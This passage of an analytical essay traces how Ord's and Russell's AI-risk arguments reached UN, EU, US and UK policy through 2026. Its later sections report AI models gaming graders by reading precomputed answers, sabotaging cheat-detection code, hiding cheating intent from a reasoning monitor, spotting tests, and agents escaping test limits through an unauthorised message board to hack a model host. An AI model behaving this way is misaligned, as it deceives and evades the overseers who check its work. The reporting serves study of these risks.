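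(1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰ = 0.001, so p ≈ 0.0034

That is about 1 in 290, which Ord rounds to 1 in 300. His best guess is lower still, at under 1 in 2,000.

The method fails for human-made risks, as Ord points out, because people have faced them only since 1945. Three-quarters of a century of survival gives

(1 − p)^0.75 = 0.001, so p = 0.9999

so the same test would rule out only a risk above 99.99 percent per century. Anyone who wants to know whether a human-made risk is serious therefore needs an account of how the disaster would happen. Ord supplies one for nuclear war, in which soot from burning cities blocks the sun and crops fail. He does the same for engineered pandemics, and adds that the Biological Weapons Convention has four employees and a smaller budget than a typical McDonald's. He gives no such account for AI. An endnote refers readers to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Russell's *Human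 Compatible*.

The article gives a general warning about AI, and a footnote points to the misspecification argument. Ord's authorship is very strong evidence that he had access to the UNDP, but no government had agreed to his argument. The UNDP states at the front of the volume that its findings are not the official position of the agency or of any member state.

Ord probably kept his discussion of AI short because he was arguing for institutions that would deal with all existential risks together, and AI supports that case mainly as one more such risk. In a comment that FHI published, he said the UN already worked on individual dangers such as nuclear weapons but had done less on "existential risk as a whole". According to his article, this gap exists because protection from extinction is a public good. A country with 1 percent of the world's people gets roughly 1 percent of the benefit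 of anything it spends on that protection, so each country waits for the others. Governments also tend to negotiate a new treaty for every new danger, decades after it appears.

Two years later he contributed again, and the United Nations thanked him in the 2021/2022 Human Development Report, which included his article on what kind of institution could make humanity safe from existential risk. According to the version reposted in *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war*, such an institution would need skilled forecasters, the trust of many nations, the ability to coordinate them and support lasting for generations. He gave nuclear war and climate change as examples of existing dangers. He referred to "new technologies and developments" but did not name AI, although by his own estimate it was a hundred times as likely as either to cause an existential catastrophe.

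### *Our Common Agenda*

In September 2021 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, published a list of proposals for the UN's future. Ord was one of the outside experts invited to contribute. He stressed that "future generations" does not just mean young people, and that international institutions should prepare for disasters worse than Covid, including existential ones.

Both points appear in the United Nations report *Our Common Agenda* (2021). It treats young people and future generations separately in one chapter and warns of "extreme, global catastrophic or even existential risks" in another. Guterres proposed a Declaration on Future Generations, a special envoy to represent them, a report on global risks every five years and an Emergency Platform that would bring leaders together in a crisis. Ord wrote on Twitter that he had never imagined seeing so many proposals of this kind in one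 UN report.

This is the strongest case for Ord's influence outside Britain, because he had access, gave specific advice and saw it reflected in the text. But Guterres had also consulted governments, youth networks and think tanks, and one online exercise had collected more than 520 proposals from over 1,750 participants. The annex on the consultations does not name individual contributors, so readers cannot tell from it whose advice mattered. The drafters also used Ord's main term loosely. Elsewhere in the document they called large-scale disinformation an existential risk to humanity, which does not fit his definition.

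The document covers AI in much less detail. Guterres suggested that a Global Digital Compact, an agreement on principles for the online world, could promote regulation of AI "to ensure that this is aligned with shared global values". "This" could mean either the AI or the regulation. If it means the AI, the sentence uses the vocabulary of alignment, perhaps by chance. Even then, it falls short of the alignment claim, because the document lists the proposal with internet access and data protection and does not connect it with catastrophe.

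The document's section on major risks does not name AI. Its closest reference is to "technological or scientific developments gone awry", the last item in a list that also includes pandemics and cyberattacks. Guterres wanted preparations to be "agnostic as to the type of crisis", the approach the Lords committee chose three months later. The approach has the same weakness here, because an Emergency Platform would meet only after a crisis had begun.

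The document does call for internationally agreed limits on lethal autonomous weapons, as Russell and many others had done. Twelve days after it was published, Boris Johnson quoted Ord in a climate speech to the General Assembly.

### What reached the Pact for the Future

World leaders adopted the UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024) in September 2024, at a summit that Guterres had proposed in *Our Common Agenda*. In its second paragraph, they warn of "rising catastrophic and existential risks" and accept that many of these result from people's own decisions. Ord's article on the subject, four years earlier, was a signed contribution that bound nobody, while the Pact was adopted in the name of heads of government.

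The Declaration on Future Generations and the Global Digital Compact are annexes to the Pact. Global Issues' *Pact for the Future* (2024) calls the Compact the first truly worldwide agreement on the international regulation of AI and says it obliges governments to set up a scientific panel on AI and begin a dialogue on governing it. This overstates the Compact's force, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states and a panel that assesses evidence does not regulate anyone.

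The Oman Observer's *Will we survive the next 100 years?* reports that Ord cited the UN Secretary-General's 2021 document as an example of growing interest in reducing the risk of extinction, while keeping his own estimate at one in six. The claim is fair for existential risk in general, but the panel and the dialogue on AI came after ChatGPT, when almost any international body would have wanted something similar, so they are weak evidence that anything he wrote in 2020 had an influence.

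### The European draft that regulated uses

The European Commission published its draft AI Act on 21 April 2021. The draft sorted AI by use. A few uses would be banned, and high-risk uses, such as sifting job applications or scoring exams, would have to meet strict requirements. Most other uses would face few rules or none.

This scheme suits a program built for one purpose better than a language model sold for general use. Under the draft, a small company that turned such a model into a recruitment tool would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, while the model's developer would have had almost no duties.

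Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021), including several of the Cambridge researchers behind *Future Proof*, responded that August with *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation*. They welcomed the draft but thought that eight categories of high-risk use were too few for such a fast-moving technology.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), the non-profit that had funded Russell's film about killer drones, lobbied for longer. It had organised an open letter from European AI researchers before the draft appeared, according to its page on the law, *EU AI Act*. It followed with the *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* on 4 August 2021. Its three main requests were to take account of AI's full and future risks, protect fundamental rights better and boost European innovation, according to *Literature note on Future of Life*. The example of a risk was OpenAI's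 language model GPT-3, which tended to write about Muslims in connection with shootings and bombs.

### How the institute argued for general-purpose rules

That autumn, Slovenia, which then chaired the talks among member states, added general-purpose AI to the text as an exemption. Under its new Article 52a, putting a general-purpose system on the market would not by itself bring the system within the law. The Future of Life Institute wanted the law to cover these systems. It put the subject first in its *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (March 2022) and drafted replacement articles in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (May 2022).

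The May paper argues mostly from cost and fairness, following ALLAI, a Dutch responsible-AI organisation. If the law left out the developers, every small firm using their models would have to test something it had not built and could not inspect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 firms build on one model. If each spends 1,000 hours testing it, the total is 300,000 hours. If the developer spends 20,000 hours testing the model once, and each firm then needs only 100 hours for its own product, the total is 50,000. The argument appeals both to people who want less regulation and to those who want more, which probably helped.

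FLI also argued that one flaw could spread to hundreds of products. It cited cases in which GPT-3 and similar models had produced extremist content, shown anti-Muslim bias or revealed personal data. It also cited a chatbot that told a person to commit suicide, though the "person" was a tester playing a patient. Models could also surprise their makers, as when GPT-3 turned out to be able to write simple programs.

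Russell's explanation would have fitted these examples well. Developers trained GPT-3 to predict the next word, an objective that leaves out whether the words are true, kind or private. A model that gets better at predicting what people write online will also get better at writing the worst of it. But FLI did not make this argument, mention objectives or name Russell in the paper. The paper is at most a warning about present harms, which puts it below the lowest of the three levels. An official persuaded by it would have learned why developers should share the burden of testing, but not why a machine's aims go wrong.

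Russell's part in the change is therefore hard to establish. He had worked with FLI for years and shared its general concern, so he may have encouraged the campaign, but this is a guess without a submission or an official's account that ties him to these articles.

### Two meanings of "general-purpose"

Russell prefers the name "general-purpose AI" for machines that can do everything people can, but in Brussels the phrase meant something far more modest, so its use in the law is not good evidence of his influence. In its May 2022 proposal, the Future of Life Institute explained that a system able to spot both skin cancer and potholes has two quite different purposes, and that a general-purpose system has many more. Its examples included AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II.

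Russell told his audiences in 2021 that general-purpose AI was a long way off, while legislators were writing rules for products already on sale. Both were right, because they meant different things by the term. It appears dozens of times in the Act, but not in Russell's sense.

### Who else wanted the change

Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, had suggested a version of FLI's recommendation in a draft opinion for the legal affairs committee. France, which took over the chair from Slovenia for the first half of 2022, began to turn the exemption into obligations. FLI joined other groups in another letter on the subject that October. On 6 December 2022 the member states agreed a common position that included duties for general-purpose systems, which can't have been a response to ChatGPT because it had been released only six days earlier.

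There is therefore a fairly good case that FLI influenced the text. FLI asked for a specific change when the official text took the opposite position, and it kept asking for over a year. The change also came before the event that could have explained it had it come later. However, ALLAI and Voss wanted the same change, and the French government had its own reasons for revising the text.

Some later supporters of including general-purpose AI in the EU AI Act had little sympathy for worries about superintelligence. In April 2023 researchers led by Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute published a brief saying that the law must cover general-purpose AI throughout its life. Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* lists 57 further signatories and names Timnit Gebru, one of the sharpest critics of talk about human extinction from AI, among the other leaders.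 The first point in AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act* is that the category is expansive and the law must apply to a range of technologies. Someone who had read only about biased software could fully support that point.

FLI changed its emphasis after ChatGPT. In May 2022 the institute had led with the burden on small firms. Brakel and Uuk's *FLI Position Paper* (2023), written in July for the final negotiations on the AI Act, opens with warnings from AI pioneers about "the safety threat from advanced AI systems". Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, worked from the Parliament's June version of the law and warned that it might change within weeks. Their subtitle compares adding general-purpose models to the Act to fitting a square peg into a round hole, which is reasonable because the Act is organised by purpose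 and these models have no set purpose.

### What the Act requires now

The negotiators reached agreement in December 2023, and the Act came into force on 1 August 2024. It defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act did not adopt FLI's suggested definition, a list of functions such as translation and speech recognition, but it came closer to the duties FLI had proposed.

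| FLI's proposal, May 2022 | The final Act |
|---|---|
| Give instructions and safety information to firms further down the supply chain | Adopted in substance, with exceptions for some open-source models |
| Assess foreseeable misuse, and keep checking for new risks | Required for models with systemic risk |
| Meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Cybersecurity required for models with systemic risk |
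| Register in the EU's database | Developers notify the Commission of models with systemic risk, and it publishes a list |
| Pass an assessment involving an outside body before sale | Not adopted |

"Systemic risk" means, roughly, large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society that comes from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has it if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is six times the model's parameters times the words or word fragments it learned from. For GPT-3 this gives

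6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10²³

about a thirtieth of the threshold. So the model behind most of FLI's examples would probably have escaped the strictest rules.

Developers of models above the threshold must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect their models from theft, and evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. These duties have applied since August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market by then. The Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover since August 2026. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone the rules on high-risk uses did not change these dates.

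The alignment claim appears in the Act, but only in the recitals, which explain the law without creating duties. Recital 110 lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that developers should consider, and also mentions models that copy themselves. According to the recital, "international approaches" identified these risks, which suggests that the source was the diplomacy of 2023 rather than a book. The recital does not explain why a model's aims would depart from what people intend. Developers can meet the duty to evaluate with tests that target this problem or tests that barely cover it, so a lot depends on the people who write the detailed guidance.

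### American texts

The publisher's description of *The Precipice* on the bookseller Nextory's site lists the US National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range analysis for American leaders, among the bodies Ord has advised. In spring 2021 the council published *Global Trends 2040*. Its short passage on existential risks mentions AI only in the general phrase "runaway AI", alongside engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. Ord warns of all four, but so had Bostrom years earlier. The publisher's description gives no date or subject for Ord's advice, so it cannot show that the advice influenced this passage.

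The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018, published its final report in March 2021. The commission's chair was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Most of the report's several hundred pages are about staying ahead of China, but one passage says that leaps in AI's abilities may require new policies and technical work so that systems are "aligned with goals and values". The commissioners used the language of alignment without linking it to catastrophe, much as Guterres would six months later, so their report does not make the alignment claim either.

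Nothing in that passage points to Russell specifically. The commission had its own expert on the subject, Microsoft's chief scientist Eric Horvitz, who had helped to organise a study of AI's long-term future in 2008 and 2009, a decade before *Human Compatible*. The commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, the policy Russell had pressed for hardest. They did want only humans to be able to authorise the use of nuclear weapons, a position they took three months before *Future Proof*, a British think tank's report, recommended the same.

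In June 2022, Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, the bill closest to Ord's language. Congress passed a version that December as part of the annual defence act. It requires an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years and a strategy for looking after the public if a catastrophe happens. The long horizon matters because it covers much more of the risk Ord described. If his 1 in 10 chance of an AI catastrophe is spread evenly over the century, as in the earlier comparison with Britain's risk assessment, the chance is about 1 in 32 over 30 years and 1 in 475 over the two years Britain's assessment covers.

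However, the law's wording is evidence against direct borrowing from *The Precipice*. The law defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction, while Ord's definition also covers a permanent collapse or an unrecoverable dystopia. Someone drafting from his book would probably have kept the wider meaning, though they could have chosen to narrow it. The law also does not name AI. It refers to "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies, which would cover a misaligned AI system as well as a laboratory leak.

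Russell testified to the Senate in 2023, too late to influence any of these texts. The assessment that Congress had ordered, written by the RAND Corporation, appeared in October 2024 and covered six hazards, including AI.

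## After ChatGPT: people, institutions and the argument, 2023–2026

All three contributors to the AI chapter of *Future Proof*, the 2021 report on extreme risks, later worked for the British government or close to it. One, Jade Leung, became the Prime Minister's AI adviser. The misspecification argument was less successful. By November 2026 British officials were warning openly that nobody can make an AI system reliably do what its developers intend, but they seldom explained why, and language models had changed part of the explanation.

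### Where the contributors went

Before she joined OpenAI, Leung helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI inside Ord's institute at Oxford, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung*. In autumn 2023 she joined the Frontier AI Taskforce, a new research team in the British government, as Computer Weekly reported. The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, and by the following May she was its chief technology officer, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. Keir Starmer's government announced her as his AI adviser in *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025), and she split her time between Downing Street and the institute. Under Andy Burnham she became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to a newer AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*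 (2026).

Markus Anderljung spent much of 2022 on loan to the Cabinet Office, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him. He advised on how Britain should regulate AI. He later served as a vice-chair of the group drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to GovAI's *Markus Anderljung*. The code mattered because the AI Act mentions alignment only in a recital. Companies that sign the final version, from July 2025, must assess four risks, one of which is loss of control. Many other experts worked on the code, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, so Anderljung deserves only part of the credit.

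Jess Whittlestone left Cambridge to become head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), according to GovAI's *Jess Whittlestone*. CLTR reported that she attended the first day of the government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024, and Ord moved to the university's AI Governance Initiative.

The investor Matt Clifford came to the subject from outside this group. He interviewed Angus Mercer, Sophie Dannreuther and Gregory Lewis about *Future Proof* on his podcast the week after its publication. In 2023 he became one of Rishi Sunak's two representatives for the summit and vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board. He later advised Starmer on AI until July 2025, when he left for personal reasons and Leung replaced him (Markson 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). Clifford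 had therefore heard CLTR's case two years before he helped to plan the summit. But the podcast concentrated on biosecurity, and an investor in technology start-ups has his own reasons to follow AI.

### The word "frontier" and the work of the institute

Leung, Anderljung and Whittlestone wrote together again in July 2023, when they and about twenty others published *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper on how governments could control the most capable models. Officials may have taken the word "frontier" from it. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how the term caught on that summer. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft formed a Frontier Model Forum, and in September the government named the Frontier AI Taskforce. A shared unusual word is better evidence of influence than a general resemblance, but ministers could equally have heard it from the companies,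 including OpenAI, where Leung still worked when the paper came out.

The paper defined frontier models by their possible dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks. A model can have such skills whatever its objective, and a terrorist could misuse one that obeyed its user perfectly. The definition therefore includes no explanation of why a machine might pursue the wrong aims.

The AI Security Institute, as ministers renamed it in February 2025, tests leading systems before their release and has more than £15 million for research grants. In summer 2025 it launched a fund for alignment research. The experts who wrote the annex to Ord's evidence had asked the Lords for public spending of this kind in January 2021, and the government promised then that a general research programme would "support safety". The fund is the closest Britain has come to paying for what they requested. But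 it came four years later, after ChatGPT, from an institute where Leung was in charge of technology, so any influence is more likely to have come through the people involved than through the annex.

### Did a small network take over?

*Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023), an article in the magazine *spiked*, makes the charge most harshly: "The weirdos have captured Westminster." Its writer blamed movements including effective altruism, whose followers try to do the most good with their money and careers, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. The writer argued that these ideas would have stayed obscure without money from Silicon Valley billionaires such as Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried.

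Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, gave large grants to Ord's institute at Oxford. A more careful study, *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024) by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes how donors and online communities helped to create AI safety as a field. It examines how the field produces knowledge and does not show that the field changed what any government did.

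Critics can find support in the Taskforce's own account. Its chair, the entrepreneur Ian Hogarth, wrote in the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) that his department had employed one frontier AI researcher when he arrived in June. Eleven weeks later his team had more than 50 years of combined experience, and by the second report, Hogarth's *Frontier AI Taskforce*, it had 150. He had recruited from DeepMind and Microsoft, but also from the Center for AI Safety, the alignment organisation Redwood Research, and the centre Russell founded at Berkeley. The Taskforce also partnered with ARC Evals, which tested models for dangerous abilities and was part of a research centre co-founded by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on the Taskforce's advisory board.

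A government that wanted such people within weeks had few places to look, because hardly anybody outside the companies had spent years on catastrophic risks from AI. Philanthropists had paid for much of their work. Hogarth could have ended up with a team from one network without anybody planning it. Even so, that team would have had more say over what to test than researchers who studied biased software.

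The charge fits other names on Hogarth's list less well. Three of his first seven advisers worked in national security, including the director of GCHQ, and a fourth was a family doctor. The security firm Trail of Bits put Heidy Khlaaf in charge of its work for the Taskforce. She later became chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which campaigns mostly about the harm AI companies already cause.

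The summit attracted the same complaints. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government acknowledged that critics disliked the narrow guest list and "doom-laden" focus, but he thought Sunak deserved credit for trying to lead. A week after the summit, the senior official Emran Mian told MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the division between people worried about present harms and those worried about extinction was "massively oversold". Clifford added that government researchers had shown delegates a model that gave less ambitious advice to people who seemed working class (*Oral evidence*, 2023).

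That disproves the claim that the organisers ignored bias. It doesn't show who chose the priorities, and Clifford told the same MPs that the summit had concentrated "in particular on catastrophic risk". When ministers renamed the institute, they said it would not focus on bias.

Some of the same people have since moved into the AI industry, or back into it. Whittlestone knows that many AI safety experts work for AI companies and so face conflicts of interest, according to her profile in TIME. Clifford took a global lobbying role at Anthropic but intended to keep chairing ARIA, a public body that funds advanced research. In a September 2026 letter to the AI minister, Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Sunak has also become an adviser to Anthropic. Neither job can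 explain the government's decisions in 2023, but both are a fair reason to ask how closely ministers and companies were working together.

A captured government would probably have passed more laws. The companies at Bletchley agreed to let governments test their next models, but Clifford told MPs that in theory they could "walk away from it tomorrow". Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but the party had not introduced them a year later, when Ritchie and colleagues wrote their history. Taylor's *The UK's AI Security Institute* (October 2026) found the institute "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder.

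### What changed between March and June 2023

In a March 2023 white paper on AI regulation, ministers called it "premature" to act on large language models. By June Sunak had announced an international summit on AI safety, and his £100 million taskforce, originally meant to help the economy adopt reliable AI, was turning to safety as well.

The network cannot easily explain that timing, because its access to officials had brought little change in policy until then. Ord had made his proposals two years earlier, and the government had put non-aligned AGI in its strategy in 2021. Anderljung had spent much of 2022 in the Cabinet Office, but in July of that year the government told regulators to focus on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks", nearly the opposite of what *Future Proof* had recommended.

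Ritchie and colleagues emphasise developments outside government, though their account is partly Anderljung's own view of events he took part in. ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users by early 2023. In March an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to pause the training of models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months, and Russell, Hogarth and Musk signed it. Geoffrey Hinton, who had led the 2012 breakthrough in deep learning, left Google to speak freely about the risks. At the end of May he and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The three chief executives also met Sunak that month and argued that Britain could lead a summit.

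Reporters saw the same causes. The New Statesman linked the government's tougher tone to "apocalyptic warnings" from scientists and to panic about ChatGPT. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) described policymakers as "in a state of panic" when Sunak announced the meeting. Clifford gave MPs a calmer reason. GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and he expected companies to release models in 2024 that cost 10 to 100 times as much and had abilities nobody could predict.

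Sunak's own interest mattered too. *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, written by officials who reviewed his job at Anthropic, describes him as "the driving force" behind the summit. A Lords committee had already proposed a London summit on AI ethics in 2018, the year before *Human Compatible* was published.

But these explanations overlap. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the first letter, had funded Russell's film about killer drones. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the second, became a partner of the Taskforce. Hinton is a different case, because he said the abilities of the new models had changed his mind about how soon machines would overtake people.

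Ministers probably acted because of ChatGPT, and the network then influenced what they did. Without these researchers, the government would probably still have founded a body to test AI, since the United States announced one at the same time. But the British government might have spent less and been less concerned about extreme risks. Britain gave its institute far more money than the Americans or the EU gave theirs, but Sunak's ambitions could explain that as easily as anybody's advice.

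### Russell in the Senate

On 25 July 2023 Russell testified to a Senate subcommittee, as did Bengio (U.S. Senate, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2023). In his written testimony, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), Russell described his research as an attempt to work out how people can keep power, "forever", over entities that will eventually be more powerful than they are.

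Russell summarised the misspecification argument in a few lines of his opening statement, which his Berkeley centre published as *AI Regulation* (2023). He again used King Midas and feeds that maximise clicks as examples. He also made a point that is not in *Human Compatible*, that people do not even know what objectives large language models have. He said the models learn to imitate human beings and probably absorb human goals in the process.

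Russell asked for a right to know whether you are dealing with a machine, a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people, and the recall of systems that break the rules. He also wanted a kill switch for any system that breaks into other computers or copies itself. A senator could support all of this without accepting anything he said about objectives, because a kill switch would be just as useful against a hacker's program. But a law requiring a switch would not be enough if, as Russell argues, a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to disable it.

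### What language models changed

In Russell's standard model a designer writes down an objective. Developers of language models write down very little of what they want. They first train a network to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of human text. Then they show people pairs of answers and ask which is better, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts those choices:

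P(people prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Finally, they train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced a version of this method in 2017.

It resembles Russell's third principle, that machines should learn what people want from how people behave. But it leaves out his second, that the machine should remain uncertain about what they want, because the score is a fixed objective once the final stage of training begins.

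A learned objective can also be wrong. Suppose, in an invented example, that people choose a confident guess over an honest "I don't know" 55 percent of the time because they can't check the guess. The reward model will score the guess higher by ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.2. The best-scoring policy then multiplies the odds of a guess by exp(0.2 ÷ β), where β is the strength of the penalty.

| Training | Share of answers that are confident guesses |
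|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Strong penalty (β = 0.2) | 73% |
| Weaker penalty (β = 0.1) | 88% |
| Weakest penalty (β = 0.05) | 98% |

People were almost evenly divided, yet the most heavily trained model hardly ever responds that it doesn't know. Christiano's team saw something similar in 2017. A simulated robot hand they were training to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which made the people judging the video think it had succeeded.

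Language models also improved matters in a way that Pinker and Mitchell might have predicted, by picking up a good deal of common sense from human writing. A chatbot asked for ways to cut carbon dioxide does not suggest getting rid of people. In a 2024 talk revisiting *The Precipice*, Ord observed that the leading systems when he wrote the book were game-playing agents trained by reward, and that language models had since replaced them.

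In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, a talk at a 2024 meeting of safety researchers, Russell explained why he thought language models had made things worse. People act on goals, he argued, and the simplest way for a network to imitate them is to acquire something like those goals, which it will then pursue on its own account. He mentioned chatbots that tried to persuade users to marry them, which is a normal goal for a person but a "deviant" one for a machine.

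This argument is more speculative than the one about misspecified objectives. A novelist can write convincing dialogue for a murderer without wanting to kill anybody, and a network might likewise represent the goals of many characters without adopting any. The argument also has no theorem like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's to support it. But it explains how a system could end up with harmful goals that no designer chose, which the standard model does not.

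In his spring 2022 essay, Russell forecast that AI would move away from deep learning within a decade, though he admitted this view was "far from universally shared". His reasons included deep learning's need for large amounts of data and its failures in unfamiliar situations. ChatGPT appeared that November, and companies responded by building much larger networks. By 2024 Russell still thought language models might be a detour, but he conceded that his alternative, assistance games, was not ready. The most advanced such system he described could help people build things in the video game Minecraft.

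Russell also rejects the approach of Britain's institute, which mostly tests models that companies have already trained. He calls it a "conceptual trap" to take a finished system and then try to make it safe, as if an alien spaceship had landed and engineers had to make it harmless. He would rather have developers prove in advance that a system cannot cross certain lines, such as copying itself without permission. The institute has nonetheless hired at least one researcher with experience at Russell's centre.

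### Rewards that still miss the point

Researchers use the term reward hacking for cases where a trained system scores well by means its designers did not intend. ARC Evals, by then independent and renamed METR, measured it in June 2025. OpenAI's model o3 cheated in about 30 percent of attempts at a set of difficult AI research tasks, but in only 0.7 percent of attempts at a broader set of software tasks. In one case, o3 was supposed to make a program run faster, but it searched the computer's memory for the answer that the grading software had already worked out. METR suggested that o3 cheated more often on the research tasks because it could read their scoring code.

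Difficulty may have contributed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model passes a test 60 percent of the time by solving the problem and 95 percent of the time by cheating, and that reviewers catch a fraction d of the cheats and award them nothing. Honesty earns more only if

0.95 × (1 − d) < 0.6, so d > 0.37

For a problem that the model can solve only 10 percent of the time, reviewers would have to catch 89 percent of cheating. Training therefore rewards cheating most on the hardest problems, which are often the hardest to check.

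METR's researchers then asked o3 ten times whether its cheating was what the user had wanted, and it answered no every time. Russell had told Rodney Brooks and Steven Pinker that a machine could understand what people meant and still have no reason to do it. Together, o3's cheating and its answers are the clearest evidence so far that he was right. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model's later answers may not reveal what affected its behaviour at the time. Pinker could also point out that METR caught the cheating and that nobody was hurt.

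In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat at programming tasks during training also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to help write software for detecting cheats, it sabotaged the work 12 percent of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. Neither Russell nor Ord had predicted this. In their accounts the machine pursues the flawed objective itself, whereas this model seems to have learned from the cheating how to behave in general.

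Attempts to train the cheating away can hide it instead. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described training a model on programming tasks while a second model read its written reasoning, in which it often stated openly that it meant to cheat. When the researchers penalised it for such thoughts, it still cheated often but learned to leave its intentions out of the reasoning, because the penalty partly rewarded hiding them.

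In April 2023 Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he had described one way people could lose control. He argued that machine learning would make people better at getting what they can measure, which may drift away from what they want. This is the misspecification argument with a measurement in place of a written objective. Christiano published it seven months before *Human Compatible* came out, so it is not evidence of Russell's influence.

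### How officials explain loss of control

At Bletchley in November 2023, governments including those of the United States and China signed a declaration warning of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act repeats that phrase word for word. This is unusually good evidence that the alignment claim entered European law by way of the British summit, but it doesn't trace the claim further back to a book. A week after the summit, Clifford used similar wording with MPs, defining one part of safety as how far a system's actions "align with the intentions of the user". Neither he nor the declaration explained why a system might fail to act as people intend.

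The summit also commissioned a scientific report, with Bengio in charge. The first full edition, published in January 2025, covers two ways a system can acquire the wrong goals. It can be given the wrong reward (misspecification), or it can learn the wrong lesson from a correct one (misgeneralisation). In a well-known experiment on misgeneralisation, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the far right of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right and ignored it. Even a perfect objective would not have prevented this, so Russell's diagnosis was incomplete as well as hard to act on.

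Later editions focused more on evidence and safeguards. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with published plans for managing the risks of their most capable models, more than twice as many as a year before. The February 2026 edition warned that models were getting better at telling tests from real use, which makes tests less informative. It made no policy recommendations, as the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* points out.

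| Text | Cause of losing control | Level of content |
|---|---|---|
| Russell's Senate statement, July 2023 | Misspecified objectives, and unknown goals learned from human text | Misspecification argument |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Poor alignment with human intent | Alignment claim |
| First full scientific report, January 2025 | Misspecified rewards, and goals that generalise wrongly | Misspecification argument, with a second cause |
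| AI Security Institute's letter, November 2026 | No reliable way to make a model act as intended | Alignment claim |
| Burnham's statement, November 2026 | AI that improves itself without human direction | General warning, with the alignment claim implied |

*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) is the frankest official British text on the subject. The institute's directors wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current techniques would keep more capable systems safe, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). Five years earlier, the government had said only that it took the risk of non-aligned AGI seriously.

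Onwurah's letter describes how, in July 2026, several OpenAI agents got round the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. She asked the minister whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. The incident shows that AI agents can escape limits that people set for them, but she does not explain why these ones did, so the incident can't be used as evidence for or against the misspecification argument.

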